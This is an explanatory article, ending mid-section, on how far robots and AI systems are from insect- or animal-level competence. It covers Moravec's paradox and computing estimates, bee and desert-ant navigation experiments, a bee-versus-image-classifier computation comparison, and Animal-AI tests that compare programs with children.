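# How far machines are from insect-level ability, and whether large amounts of work can soon be delegated to animal-level machines

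## What "insect-level" and "animal-level" mean

Insect-level and animal-level are informal grades that roboticists and forecasters give to machines by comparing them with living animals. They use these grades to ask how far present robots and AI systems are from the competence of an insect or other animal in surroundings not prepared for the machines, and whether people could soon delegate large amounts of work to such machines.

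Animals appeal to forecasters partly because there are no other working examples to compare machines with. *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency*, an essay in The Transmitter on what neuroscience can offer AI, calls animals the only known successful autonomous agents. It opens with a mouse that raids a pantry day after day with more skill than the most sophisticated robots. Animals also provide many levels of ability below the human one. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) argued that robotics retraces the evolution of animal minds, with researchers adding capabilities a few at a time and producing machines that resemble animals with more and more complex nervous systems. Even a low level might be enough for useful work. Some years later, in *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec judged that the brainpower of a guppy would be enough to guide working robots reliably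 through unfamiliar places.

### Moravec's paradox

People are a poor yardstick for computers, because computers easily beat them at some things and do much worse at others. Moravec described this contrast, known as Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to get adult-level performance out of computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility (quoted in Arvind Narayanan, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, AI as Normal Technology, 2026).

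In 1991 Moravec used chess as an example. Two desk-sized computers at Carnegie Mellon University, where he worked, played among the hundred best players in the world, but somebody had to type in the moves. A robot built at the time to find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would have been complicated and unreliable. The first programs with cameras and arms, in the early 1970s, had taken hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether.

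Moravec's explanation is that survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are, in absolute terms, not very good at it. They overlook how well they see and move because everyone else does too, as do most animals. If Moravec is right, matching an insect is harder than it looks, because a fly is good at things that evolved over a very long time.

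Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, found the explanation incomplete, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He added a second condition: evolution refines a skill only if doing it better helps survival and reproduction. People vary little in such skills, and they mistake that low variation for ease. Erdil used this to predict a rough order of automation, with the abstract parts of research, software engineering and novel-writing ahead of car repair, plumbing and surgery. He called this speculative, but if the order is even roughly right, a good deal of work could be delegated before any machine has an animal's vision and dexterity.

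Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox. He writes that nobody has tested it, and that a test would need a sample of all tasks, each with a score for people and a score for machines. Researchers pay attention to the tasks on which the two scores differ and ignore the thousands that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and the many that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or hit songs. Leaving those out produces a negative correlation between the scores even if there is none across all tasks. He adds that reasoning programs have done well in closed domains with fully specified rules, especially chess, and have failed in open ones. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of a skill beyond machines until deep learning made it possible around 2012.

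This argument about selection counts against the paradox as a law covering all tasks, but computers did reach grandmaster-level chess while robots still struggled to handle the pieces. Computer vision is a bigger problem for forecasters who rely on the paradox. Vision is an old skill, heavily shaped by evolution, and programmers struggled with it for decades before breaking through within a couple of years. So perception and movement have been hard for machines, but we can't use the paradox to predict when they will stop being hard.

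### Four meanings of "level"

Calling a robot "insect-level" can mean that it matches an insect in computing power, performance on one task, range of behaviour, or autonomy. In practice, a robot may match an insect in one of these respects but not the others, and much of the disagreement about how far machines have progressed comes from switching between these meanings.

Computing power is the easiest to put a number on. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a comparable job. His unit was the MIPS, a million computer instructions per second. The derivation runs as follows:

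- The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS.
- The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.
- Spread over 100 billion neurons, that comes to a thousandth of a MIPS per neuron.
- A housefly has about 100,000 neurons and so rates 100 MIPS, the same as one of the self-driving road vehicles that Carnegie Mellon was then testing.

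The estimate of insect-level processing power is uncertain. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* used "insectlike" for 10 MIPS, while his *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) matched insects with that year's personal computers, which ran at about 1,000 MIPS. He called extrapolating from the retina to the brain risky. The hundredfold difference hardly matters now, because machines passed insects in raw processing power long ago. Erdil puts a single H100, a chip for AI data centres, in the same range as a human brain on this measure.

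Matching an animal's computing power may not be enough to match its behaviour. Moravec said it would count against his view if robots still lacked some skill of an animal after their computers had matched its whole brain. This test has been possible for insects since about the turn of the century. *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?* (Marshall and Barron, 2024) contrasts tiny insect brains with robots that run on transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. These robots need enormous computation, long training and often a wireless link to computers elsewhere. (Marshall also works for a company, Opteran Technologies.) If Marshall and Barron are right, an insect's advantage lies in how it uses a small amount of computation, which a count of instructions per second does not measure.

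Matching an animal on one task is a modest standard, and machines have often met it. In Moravec's experience, the robots of the 1990s performed like insects on simple jobs. An ant follows a scent trail and loses its way when the trail breaks. Similarly, a factory cart follows a wire under the floor or bar codes on the walls, and loses its way when a bar code is displaced. But this comparison covers only route-following, not the other things an ant does.

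Range of behaviour refers to everything else an animal does. Animals have to find food, escape predators and find mates, and some also build nests, raise young or migrate. A machine could match a bee at one of these and be unable to do the others. Finally, autonomy refers to how well a machine can keep working without human help. Two machines may do the same jobs equally well, but one may need a person to set it up, rescue it and tell it what to do next.

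Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, passes some of these tests and fails others. According to Moravec, its special chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, while its general-purpose power was about 1,000 MIPS. Both figures exceed the estimate for a housefly. Deep Blue played chess as well as the best human player, but no insect plays chess, so a useful comparison would need a task that insects also perform. Its range was limited to chess. It also lacked autonomy, because it could not see the board or move the pieces and needed a person to do both.

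In the full sense, insect-level ability means that a machine can do everything one insect does, without help and in unprepared surroundings. This includes moving, finding its way, feeding itself, learning and recovering from mishaps. Animal-level intelligence is the same standard applied to another animal. That animal needs to be specified, because matching a bee, a mouse or a dog would require very different abilities.

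### The case against a single scale

All this still supposes that animals stand in a line and that a machine can be somewhere along it. Alan Winfield (2017), in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, denied that. No satisfactory definition of intelligence applies to every species, he pointed out, and intelligence is not one thing of which an animal has more or less. He proposed four kinds and drew them as the four arms of a star:

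- Morphological intelligence comes from the body itself. A Mars rover's wheels and their linkages give way over rocks without any command from a computer.
- Swarm intelligence arises from many individuals that react to one another with nobody in charge, as in an ant colony.
- Individual intelligence covers instinct and whatever the individual learns by trial and error in its own lifetime.
- Social intelligence is the capacity to learn from others, by imitation or by instruction.

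Winfield scored creatures on four scales, which were morphological, swarm, individual and social. Humans scored far above everything else on the individual and social scales, but the ant scored somewhat above humans on the morphological scale and far above them on the swarm scale. A crocodile scored on the morphological and individual scales, a little on the social scale, and not at all on the swarm scale. One creature ranks above another overall only if it scores at least as high on every scale, so neither the ant nor the human outranks the other. "Above the insect" therefore has no single meaning for a person or a robot.

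Winfield also rated robots, including a flock of small two-wheeled ones that scored on swarming and barely on individual intelligence. A driverless car had a simple body but a good deal of individual intelligence, probably among the most of any robot at the time. None of his robots scored on more than two kinds of intelligence, while the animals he compared with humans all scored on at least three. He thought laboratories tend to work on one kind, and that few if any attempt the hard job of combining them all in a single machine. He wrote that no robot showed even a small fraction of animals' basic survival skills.

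He called the numbers crude guesses and asked whether a crocodile really has half the individual intelligence of a human. The contrast between two arms and three rests on a handful of robots that he picked himself. He considered counting the actions an agent can choose from at any moment, but saw that nobody knows whether to count turning a motor, avoiding an obstacle, or driving to the charging station as one action. The map doesn't measure the gap between robots and animals. Its argument against a single ranking depends only on creatures differing in kind as well as in degree, which seems safe to assume.

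### Open environments, delegation and autonomy

A machine can do a job such as cleaning a floor if it has the abilities the job requires, whether it ranks above or below an ant. Moravec listed such abilities in 1991, when he wrote that a general-purpose robot should cross flat ground efficiently and rough ground and stairs safely, handle most objects, and find them when they are nearby. His later *Rise of the Robots* added commercial conditions: a reasonable price, installation and rerouting without specialists, and six months of work without trouble. Customers had routinely returned robots that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or ran over someone's foot.

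For a practical question this reply is largely right, and it works for anything the list covers. Engineers got some robots to run faultlessly for years by fixing the most frequent failure, then the next most frequent, and so on, but only on prearranged routes. An open environment is one that nobody arranged for the machine and that changes in ways its builders did not list. A machine there must also cope with situations that are not on the list, which is the reason for comparing machines with animals.

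Delegation here means handing over a task without having to watch or correct each step. Definitions in research on software agents differ somewhat. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task on the user's behalf, which leaves open how closely the user has to watch afterwards. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also requires a transfer of responsibility and accountability, clear roles and some mechanism for trust, and it normally excludes trivial outsourcing to a subroutine. Delegation saves labour by removing the need for constant watching, and a machine can work without constant watching even if it isn't much like an animal. By Moravec's count, about 100,000 self-guided vehicles had been put to work in industry by 2003, and owners could delegate hauling to the larger ones by keeping them to carefully prearranged routes.

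Autonomy has a narrow definition and a broad one. The international standards body ISO (2021) defines it in its robotics vocabulary as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. A draft of the standard adds that the degree of autonomy depends on the application. In practice, one can measure the share of its operation that a machine carries out without human intervention, and by that measure a cart that follows a buried wire may score very high.

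Ezenkwu and Starkey (2020) would not count such a cart as autonomous. In *Technical Opinion: From Animal Behaviour to Autonomous Robots*, they require five low-level attributes before they call anything autonomous rather than merely automatic: perception, actuation (the power to act on the world), learning, awareness of context, and decision-making. Above these they set four high-level attributes, which are working across domains, self-motivation, self-recovery, and finding one's own goals. They wrote that researchers had dealt extensively with the low-level attributes but that the high-level ones remained a challenge. An autonomous robot in their sense learns new skills in unpredictable situations without anyone changing its underlying algorithms.

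Ezenkwu and Starkey concluded that robots were "nowhere near" the autonomy of even the simplest animals. They cite trichoplax, a disk-shaped sea creature that coordinates its feeding without a nervous system, which counts against equating level with computing power. Their other example is weaker. They treat the ultrasound that some moths use to jam the sonar of hunting bats as a product of autonomy, but it evolved through natural selection over tens of millions of years, and no single moth worked it out. The fair comparison in robotics would be a product line that engineers improve from one model to the next.

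The paper is a 2020 opinion piece and reports no trial comparing a robot with an animal. It criticizes the methods dominant at the time, which were networks trained on human-labeled examples and reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards. Robot builders have since added other methods. The paper is best read as a record of where two specialists thought the field stood in 2020. Whether their verdict still holds depends on how newer machines perform in trials and on how much a simple animal does by itself.

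## What insects can do, and where they fail

The honeybee and the desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* are good animals to compare machines with. Both leave the nest alone to search for food, then have to find their way back to an entrance they can't see. Biologists have measured how well individual insects do this by following ants on foot and tracking bees by radar for much of the trip.

### A bee's first flights

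A worker bee spends her first two or three weeks inside the hive. Before she collects any food, she makes orientation flights. *The role of orientation flights on homing performance in honeybees* (Capaldi and Dyer, 1999) describes how the bee turns to face the hive, hovers from side to side in widening arcs, then circles upwards and disappears from view. She comes back a few minutes later, always without nectar or pollen.

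Bees that miss their orientation flight can't get home. In *Honeybees Learn Landscape Features during Exploratory Orientation Flights*, Degen, Kirbach and colleagues (2016) carried 14 of these bees to points between 65 and 253 metres from the hive and tracked them by radar. None returned to the entrance. They flew for an hour on average and covered about three kilometres, and two of them passed over the hive without stopping.

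Bees were much better at getting home after a single orientation flight. After one short flight, no more than 30 metres from the hive, 11 of 13 homing flights succeeded. After one longer flight, 40 of 50 succeeded, and the bees got home faster and straighter from the area they had explored than from elsewhere. Seven of those 10 failures were among the 12 flights made in cool, windy or sunless conditions, and three were among the other 38.

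Capaldi and Dyer found that bees learn only a small area around the hive on their first flight. After a single flight of about eight minutes, new bees set off in the right direction from places where they could see the landmarks around the hive. From a place 165 metres away, behind a wood and a small hill, they set off at random. Even at 70 metres, they did not reliably choose the right direction if they couldn't see the hive's surroundings. Foragers that had already worked in a different landscape headed home from both places after one flight in the new one. Chance explains little of this, since only one of 91 bees that had never made an orientation flight there turned up near the hive.

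Marshall and Barron say that a bee learns to navigate proficiently in twenty minutes of structured flight. That is roughly right near the hive. According to *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight*, bees know the area within about 500 metres after four to six orientation flights. At eight minutes each, those flights would take 32 to 48 minutes, but the flying time was shorter because Capaldi and Dyer started timing when they opened the hive. Bees forage over several kilometres, however, and learn the rest of that range while they work.

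A bee must also learn how the sun moves, because it can use the sun as a compass only if it knows the sun's position at each time of day. *The connection between landscapes and the solar ephemeris in honeybees* (Towne and Moscrip, 2008) describes how bees link the sun's daily movement to the landscape around the nest. Capaldi and Dyer may have seen by accident what happens without that knowledge. One August day, their beginners made the first flight under complete cloud, and the sky cleared before the release. Only three of 37 bees reached the hive, while 30 flew back to the release point. The unfamiliar sun may have confused them, or bees may explore differently under cloud. With only one such day and no comparison group, the cause is unknown.

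An experienced bee can learn where food is from another bee. A forager that has found food performs a waggle dance in the hive, which signals the food's direction and distance. *Bees equipped with radar solve waggle dance controversy* (2005) reports that bees that had followed a dance flew straight to the area around the feeding site, correcting for wind on the way, although they had never been there before.

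### A desert ant's way home

The desert ant *Cataglyphis fortis* looks for dead insects on the salt pans of Tunisia, often more than 100 metres from its nest. The ground can reach 60°C, and *Smells like home*, a paper on the ants' sense of smell, points out that a scent trail would not last long on it. Huber and Knaden (2015), in *Egocentric and geocentric navigation during extremely long foraging paths of desert ants*, discuss longer trips in which an ant walked over 1,200 metres and got more than 350 metres from home.

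The ant gets back by path integration, which means keeping track of the direct way home by adding up the directions and distances travelled. Suppose it walks stretches of length *l*₁, *l*₂ and so on in directions *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on. Its position relative to the nest is then

*x* = Σ *l*ᵢ cos *θ*ᵢ, *y* = Σ *l*ᵢ sin *θ*ᵢ

and the way home is (−*x*, −*y*). Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, list where the ant gets its inputs. Direction comes from light in the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind. Distance comes from a count of its own steps and from the way the scene moves past its eyes. Müller and Wehner (1988), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis fortis*, altered the outward routes of ants and found that they don't do the sum exactly. They use a simpler approximation, with small systematic errors.

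Navigation errors matter to a desert ant because its nest entrance is a small hole in the ground. Path integration alone can't steer an ant to a goal narrower than a few degrees, according to *Re-Visiting of Plentiful Food Sources and Food Search Strategies in Desert Ants*. An error of three degrees over 100 metres leaves the ant about five metres from the entrance. It then searches in a spiral. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, by Merkle, Knaden and Wehner, connects the layout of the search with the length of the journey, since a longer trip builds up more error. Smell and sight help at the end. Before their first foraging trip, the ants make learning walks around the nest and memorise what it looks like from different sides.

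Voegeli and colleagues tested whether ants can use stored routes for anything except going out and back. They trained ants in plain grey channels that hid everything but a strip of sky. One feeder was 4.5 metres from the nest and the other 5.7 metres, in directions 45 degrees apart. After ten training runs, each ant found the first feeder gone and a new channel open beside it, leading towards the second. The length of this shortcut follows from the two routes the ant knew:

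√(4.5² + 5.7² − 2 × 4.5 × 5.7 × cos 45°) ≈ 4.1 metres

Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on the second feeder's side. Ants that knew only one feeder split almost evenly, eight to the left and nine to the right. Two thirds is not overwhelming when guessing would give half, but the search locations are better evidence. Seeing only a narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass in a known way, and the searches peaked closer to where a distorted compass would place the second feeder than to its true location. The ants seem to have used stored directions and distances, including the errors in them.

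### Rules, numbers and a piece of string

Martin Giurfa's review *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (2025) describes experiments that suggest bees can think. Giurfa quotes Karl von Frisch, who decoded the waggle dance and held the opposite view, that the brain of a bee was "not made for thinking". In most of the experiments, a marked bee flies back and forth between her hive and the apparatus, and gets sugar water for the correct choice.

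In one experiment, bees learned the rule "choose what you were just shown". A bee saw a sample at the entrance of a Y-shaped maze, either a colour or a striped pattern, and found sugar in the arm that carried the same one. Bees trained on colours then matched stripes they had never seen, and bees trained on stripes matched colours. The rule also carried over between smells and sights. Bees could learn the opposite rule too, choosing whatever differed from the sample. They could remember the sample for only about five seconds.

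Bees can handle small numbers too. Bees trained to match two or three items succeeded with new shapes and colours, but did worse with four and increasingly failed with more. In another test, experimenters rewarded bees for choosing the smaller of two quantities between one and four, until the bees were right more than 80% of the time. When offered one item or a blank card, the bees chose the blank, as if zero came below one. But bees that had learned to match a sign to two or three items couldn't match the number of items back to the sign.

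How much of this is abstract thought is debatable. Giurfa allows that, to sort patterns by the slant of their stripes, bees may need only cells that respond to one slant and are linked to the reward. This doesn't explain how bees apply a rule learned with colours to stripes. A bigger problem for comparisons with machines is that the experimenter prepared everything, giving one bee two choices and sugar for the right one. These experiments show what a bee can learn, which may be more than it ever needs to learn while foraging.

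String pulling looks more like work. Lars Chittka (2022), writing in Natural History, describes bumblebees that could see an artificial flower under a clear table but could reach its sugar water only by pulling a string. Most of the more than 100 bees needed step-by-step training or had to watch another bee, but two solved it unaided. Those two kept reaching under the table from different positions until their feet happened to catch the string and move the flower, and then they built on that. A robot would therefore match most bumblebees at this task if it learned from a demonstration, and would do better than nearly all of them if it worked out the solution alone.

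Bees also differ in how fast they learn. Chittka's team taught workers from twelve bumblebee colonies which colour of flower held sugar, and the colonies differed nearly fivefold in learning speed. Outdoors, the colonies with the slowest learners collected 40% less nectar than those with the fastest. So "as good as a bee" can describe different levels of performance, even on one task.

### What is inborn, and the brain that does it

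Bees can fly without practice, and their routine for orientation flights is inborn. They learn what the place looks like by carrying it out. *An ‘instinct for learning’*, a history of research on such flights and walks, describes *Cerceris* wasps, which face the nest from the same direction when they leave and when they return. This suggests that they memorise a view on the way out and match it on the way back. Experienced honeybee foragers make new orientation flights after their hive is moved, as Degen, Hovestadt and colleagues (2018) recorded in *Exploratory behavior of re-orienting foragers differs from other flight patterns of honeybees*.

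A worker bee's mushroom bodies, the parts of the brain that handle much of its learning, grow by 15 to 20% when she changes from hive duties to foraging. Chittka notes that some of this growth happens shortly before she leaves the hive, so it prepares her for foraging and can't be a result of what she sees outside.

For these reasons, the twenty minutes is a poor comparison for a robot's training time. Marshall and Barron compare the two, but they also write that evolution has "pretrained" animal brains over hundreds of millions of years. A fairer comparison is with how long a finished robot takes to find its way around a new site, and how much help it needs.

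The bee does this with a brain of about one cubic millimetre that has, by Marshall and Barron's figure, fewer than 960,000 neurons, nearly ten times what Moravec allowed a housefly. They put the connections between neurons, the synapses, at under half a billion. Nobody has counted them, so the number is inferred from the wiring diagram of the fruit fly. Even the smaller of the two language models they mention has 8 billion adjustable weights, at least sixteen times as many, though a weight and a synapse are only loosely comparable. They call the brain's power use "infinitesimal" next to such a model's, but give no measurement.

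Marshall and Barron attribute this efficiency to the brain's structure, in which separate parts do separate jobs. An experiment in Giurfa's review supports the claim about separate jobs. Experimenters trained bees with two smells that each meant sugar alone but not together, so adding up the smells gave the wrong answer. Bees with an anaesthetic in their mushroom bodies failed to learn this, but they could still learn to tell smells that led to sugar from smells that did not.

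### Where insects fail

The system that guides a desert ant home also makes it fail in odd ways. If an experimenter picks up an ant at a feeder and puts it down at its own nest entrance, it does not go in. Voegeli and colleagues describe how it hurries away in the direction that would have taken it from the feeder to the nest, even though it is surrounded by the nest's smell and by nestmates running in and out. Its record of the journey resets only when it is inside the nest.

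Repetition doesn't always help either. In another experiment, researchers moved ants from the food to a second spot nearby, from which they could reach the nest only by a curved path. After dozens of trips, the ants had still not learned the direct way home. They adjusted their homeward direction, but then set out for the food off course by the same angle, because an ant's stored route to food is always its route home in reverse.

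Nothing in an ant's ordinary life carries it from the food to its nest entrance, so a rule that ignores the possibility does it no harm. The experiments test ants at the limits of the conditions they evolved to deal with. Machines have limits like this too, and it would be unfair to demand that an insect-level machine have none. But a machine's owner needs to know where they are, and a machine in a workplace may meet conditions outside its limits more often than an ant on a salt pan does.

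Insects also make mistakes in conditions closer to normal. *Cataglyphis* nests often have a small hill around the entrance. In *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing*, Jiang and Knaden (2026) caught ants on their way home and released them the same distance from a foreign nest. If the hill was about the size of their own, every ant walked up to it and climbed to the top. Their paths were less direct than usual, so they had probably noticed a difference and gone on anyway. At the edge of the entrance they hesitated and turned back, but some met the residents, which attacked them and dragged them in. When Jiang and Knaden took ants from nests with a hill to a nest without one, two of 22 walked in by themselves, and an ant that enters a foreign nest probably dies there.

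Ants become similarly confused when their surroundings repeat, as Huber and Knaden (2017) found in *Homing Ants Get Confused When Nest Cues Are Also Route Cues*. The ants search for the nest using cues they meet only there and ignore those they meet everywhere, which is sensible as long as something about the nest is unique.

A colony can withstand losses that an employer couldn't. Honeybee workers typically live for only a few weeks, but a queen can lay up to 2,000 eggs a day, according to Chittka, so there are always replacements. Degen's team saw three of 38 homing flights fail in reasonable weather. The experimenters had moved inexperienced bees, so this figure gives only a rough idea of the scale of natural deaths. A firm that lost robots at that rate would have fewer than half of them left after ten trips.

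The colony also supports workers that contribute little. Chittka's team tracked one bumblebee by radar for her entire foraging life. Almost all her trips were exploratory, even though rich flowers that other bees visited regularly were available. Chittka doubts that she brought home much, but thinks such a bee may occasionally find something valuable. A grower who hires hives for pollination can tolerate unproductive or lost bees because he pays for the whole colony, but someone who gives a task to one expensive machine needs that machine to come back.

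### A checklist for machines

The experiments give a list of abilities to look for in a machine. One that matched an insect in the full sense would have all of them at once, in the same body and without help:

- It learns a new place quickly. After one outing of ten minutes or less, it can return from nearby points where its base is out of sight.
- It keeps track of the way back over 100 metres or more without landmarks, to within a few degrees.
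- When it misses its goal it notices, and it searches more widely the less certain it is of its position.
- It recognises its own base and stays out of similar ones.
- It finds what it needs in places nobody has listed, chooses between them, and goes elsewhere when one runs out.
- It applies a rule to objects it has never met, and picks up a new movement from a demonstration.
- It relearns its surroundings after somebody moves its base.
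- It copes with wind and changing light, and its failure rate in bad weather is known as well as its rate in good weather.
- It does its computing on board and collects its own energy.
- It works for weeks without rescue, and its owner knows how often it fails to come back.

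## Tests that put animals and machines on the same task

The most direct way to compare a machine with an animal is to give both the same task and score them the same way. This is hard to arrange because a bee works for sugar and judges pictures while flying, whereas a program receives pictures as files and needs no reward.

Eleni Shor compared honeybees and computer vision models on the same task in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2021 under the name guicost. Shor wanted to check whether vision models are about as good as bees at visual tasks and use a similar amount of computation. That claim was behind Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors, a method of forecasting AI from the computing power of brains.

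### Bees and image classifiers

Shor chose few-shot learning, which means learning to tell new categories apart from a handful of examples. The choice was mainly practical, since biologists had published results for bees and computer scientists had published results for models. Shor admitted that the theoretical case for it was not very strong.

The bee results came from an experiment of 2004. Each bee flew into a maze past a sample picture and reached a chamber from which she could see four more pictures. These showed a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. Sugar water waited behind the one that matched the sample. The experimenters recorded where the bee landed first, so guessing would give 25%. They made the task harder in stages:

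- In training, the correct picture was identical to the sample. After about 80 rewarded visits each, the bees chose correctly 60% of the time.
- With new pictures, but still an identical match, they scored 61% and 62%.
- Finally, the sample came from one set of pictures and the four choices from another, so the bees had to match the category. They again scored about 60%.

The last stage is a one-shot task because the bee sees one example of each category and has to decide which category the sample belongs to. The bees had practised only exact matching before this. They got sugar for correct choices during the tests, so they may have learned a little from them, but the experimenters limited each test to about two visits per bee and gave the bees more ordinary training between tests.

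To find a comparable test for machines, Shor estimated that the bees saw each picture at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels from where they made their choice. CIFAR-FS, a standard set of test images, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, but models usually choose among five categories instead of four. Shor used a simple model of guessing and error to convert the bees' 60% into about 55% on a five-way task. Published models scored between about 70% and 90%. Shor chose the weakest, a 2019 model with 72.8%, because it was closest to the bees.

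The next step was to estimate the computation each needed to classify one picture, counted in single arithmetic operations. For the model, Shor started from a larger network of known cost and scaled it down for depth and picture size:

5 × 10⁸ × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁷

Shor's own figure is 2 × 10⁷, partly because the post mistakenly uses 122 instead of 112. The formula also assumes the two networks' layers are equally wide. Shor thought working from the model's description would probably be more accurate.

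The bee estimate takes more steps:

- A billion synapses, each active 0.3 times a second at 10 operations a time, need 3 × 10⁹ operations per second.
- A million neurons, each needing 10,000 operations per second to determine when to fire, add 10¹⁰.
- About a third of the neurons are in the mushroom bodies, which Shor took to do most of the relevant work. A third of the total is about 4 × 10⁹ per second.
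- At five seconds per choice, the bee uses 2 × 10¹⁰ operations.

That is 1,000 times as much as the model. The five-second figure is a guess, which Shor called somewhat arbitrary. The synapse count is more than double Marshall and Barron's figure, but halving it would hardly change the result, because most of the total comes from the neurons.

### "Roughly comparable" or a thousand times cheaper

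Rohin Shah, who summarised the post for the Alignment Newsletter, reported that models could match the bees with 1,000 times less computation. Shor's introduction calls the two roughly comparable in performance and computation. The descriptions differ because Shah reported the central estimate, while Shor took its uncertainty into account. The values for computation per neuron and per synapse came from Joseph Carlsmith's work on the human brain, where they span several orders of magnitude, and Shor was unsure whether they apply to bees. The bee uses about 17 times as much computation as the model if all the values are at the low end of Carlsmith's range, and about 90,000 times as much if they are all at the high end.

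Even the low end of the range favours the model, so doubts about neurons aren't enough to produce a tie. The share of the bee's brain that Shor attributed to the task matters more. Shah and Carl Shulman objected that a bee's brain does many things besides sorting pictures, while the model does nothing else. Shor counted only a third of the brain, but that is still a lot for one small task.

Shor largely conceded the point. He said this was probably the factor that biased the comparison most against bees, but he didn't correct for it because it wasn't clear how to. The post does partly defend the comparison, using Carlsmith's assumption that between 0.3% and 10% of the human visual cortex does the work of an image classifier. Applied to the bee, 10% would reduce the model's advantage from 1,000 times to 100 times, and 0.3% would reduce it to three times. Shor argued that even the lowest estimate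 leaves bees about ten times less efficient, since they were also less accurate. But a factor of three is far smaller than the errors in the other numbers. Combined with Carlsmith's low values for neurons, the 0.3% would mean the bee needs about 20 times less computation than the model. Shah guessed that a fair correction was a factor of about 50, which would mean the model needs 20 times less than the bee. The objection succeeds because the estimate can't establish which of the two needs less computation.

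Readers raised other problems with the comparison. One pointed out that it leaves out training, which takes most of a model's computation and would count against the machine. The same reader noted that engineers can cut the computation needed to run a network at least tenfold with little loss of accuracy, which would favour the machine.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. Bees did no better at finding an identical picture than at matching a category, which suggests that poor eyesight held them back more than the difficulty of categorising. Shah added that a bee may know the right answer and still fly somewhere else. The model results are out of date. By 2021 the best models scored about 90% on the same images, and Shor had deliberately picked the weakest. Machines had probably overtaken bees on this one skill by then, although the bees' pictures may have been somewhat harder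 because two of the four categories were flowers.

The bees' way of learning is more impressive than their score. They applied a rule about identical pictures to pictures that were only similar, while the model's developers had trained it for exactly this kind of test. Shor thought bees needed far fewer examples, but acknowledged that evolution may have given them some of the background knowledge.

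### A laboratory for artificial animals

Animal-AI tests a wider range of skills in a simulated laboratory where a program takes the place of the animal. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) introduced it with a competition. The program controls a ball in a fenced arena 40 times as wide as the ball. At each step, the program receives a picture of what is in front of the ball and chooses one of nine actions, such as moving forwards or turning six degrees. Green and yellow balls serve as food, while touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the attempt. The score falls with every step to imitate the hunger that makes laboratory animals hurry.

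The test set has 300 tasks in three versions each, divided into ten levels. Most come from experiments on animals. In a detour task, a wall, which may be transparent, blocks the way to the food. In a hidden-object task, the lights go out while the food rolls behind a wall, and the agent has to work out where it went. In one tool task, the food lies on a forbidden patch of floor, and the agent can get it out only with a U-shaped block.

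More than 60 teams entered the 2019 competition. The organisers gave them the arena and the objects but kept the tasks secret, so teams could not train their programs on them. The two best entries, Trrrrr and ironbar, both used versions of PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of the entries with 52 children aged six to ten. (Later papers give 59 children.) The entries did about as well as the children at basic navigation, but significantly worse at detours, at finding food by ruling out where it could not be, and at keeping track of hidden objects. Both groups did badly at using tools. The two best entries also did worse than the children overall.

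Accounts differ on where the best programs kept up with the children. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024) lists food retrieval, counting, and a level in which the lights go out at intervals. In *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), an updated description of the platform, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues found that the top two programs beat the children at retrieving food and roughly equalled them at choosing between rewards. The children also found counting hard, so matching them at it is a weak result for the machines.

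In the 2023 paper, the team also tested Dreamer-v3, then a leading general learning method that had done very well in the video game Minecraft. They trained it on one version of every task in the test set, while the competition entrants had never seen any of the tasks. Even so, Dreamer-v3 would have finished only 25th out of 64. A program with a few hand-written rules, such as steering towards food and turning when stuck, would have come 27th. A program that moved at random would have come 60th, and a plain version of PPO 61st.

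In a separate test, the agent had to press a button to release food, like a rat pressing a lever. Dreamer-v3 learned this within two million steps, and did better when training began with the agent right in front of the button. Plain PPO performed no better than chance either way. In a simple foraging task, where the agent had to collect all the fruit that fell from a tree, both learning programs and the one with hand-written rules did well. Collecting visible food is therefore weak evidence of anything like an animal's mind, though that ability may be enough for a useful machine.

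None of these scores compares a machine with an animal. The tasks come from research on crows, chimpanzees, octopuses and other species, but the living subjects in the arena were children. According to the 2022 paper, comparisons with animals can so far only be indirect, and testing children is a step towards testing animals in the arena by joystick or touchscreen. This is feasible for at least some species, since chimpanzees have found hidden fruit in a different virtual environment, though its designers did not test any programs there. Children also set a higher standard than it may appear. Without being shown how, they can't reliably bend a wire into a hook until they are eight to ten years old, so failing a test that a young child fails doesn't show that a machine is less able than every animal.

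### Language models in the arena

*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models in Animal-AI, namely Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model received a picture and wrote a short script such as "turn 90 degrees, go forward 10". The software carried out the script and sent back a new picture. Each model had three attempts at each of the 40 tasks used with the children, or 12 attempts per level.

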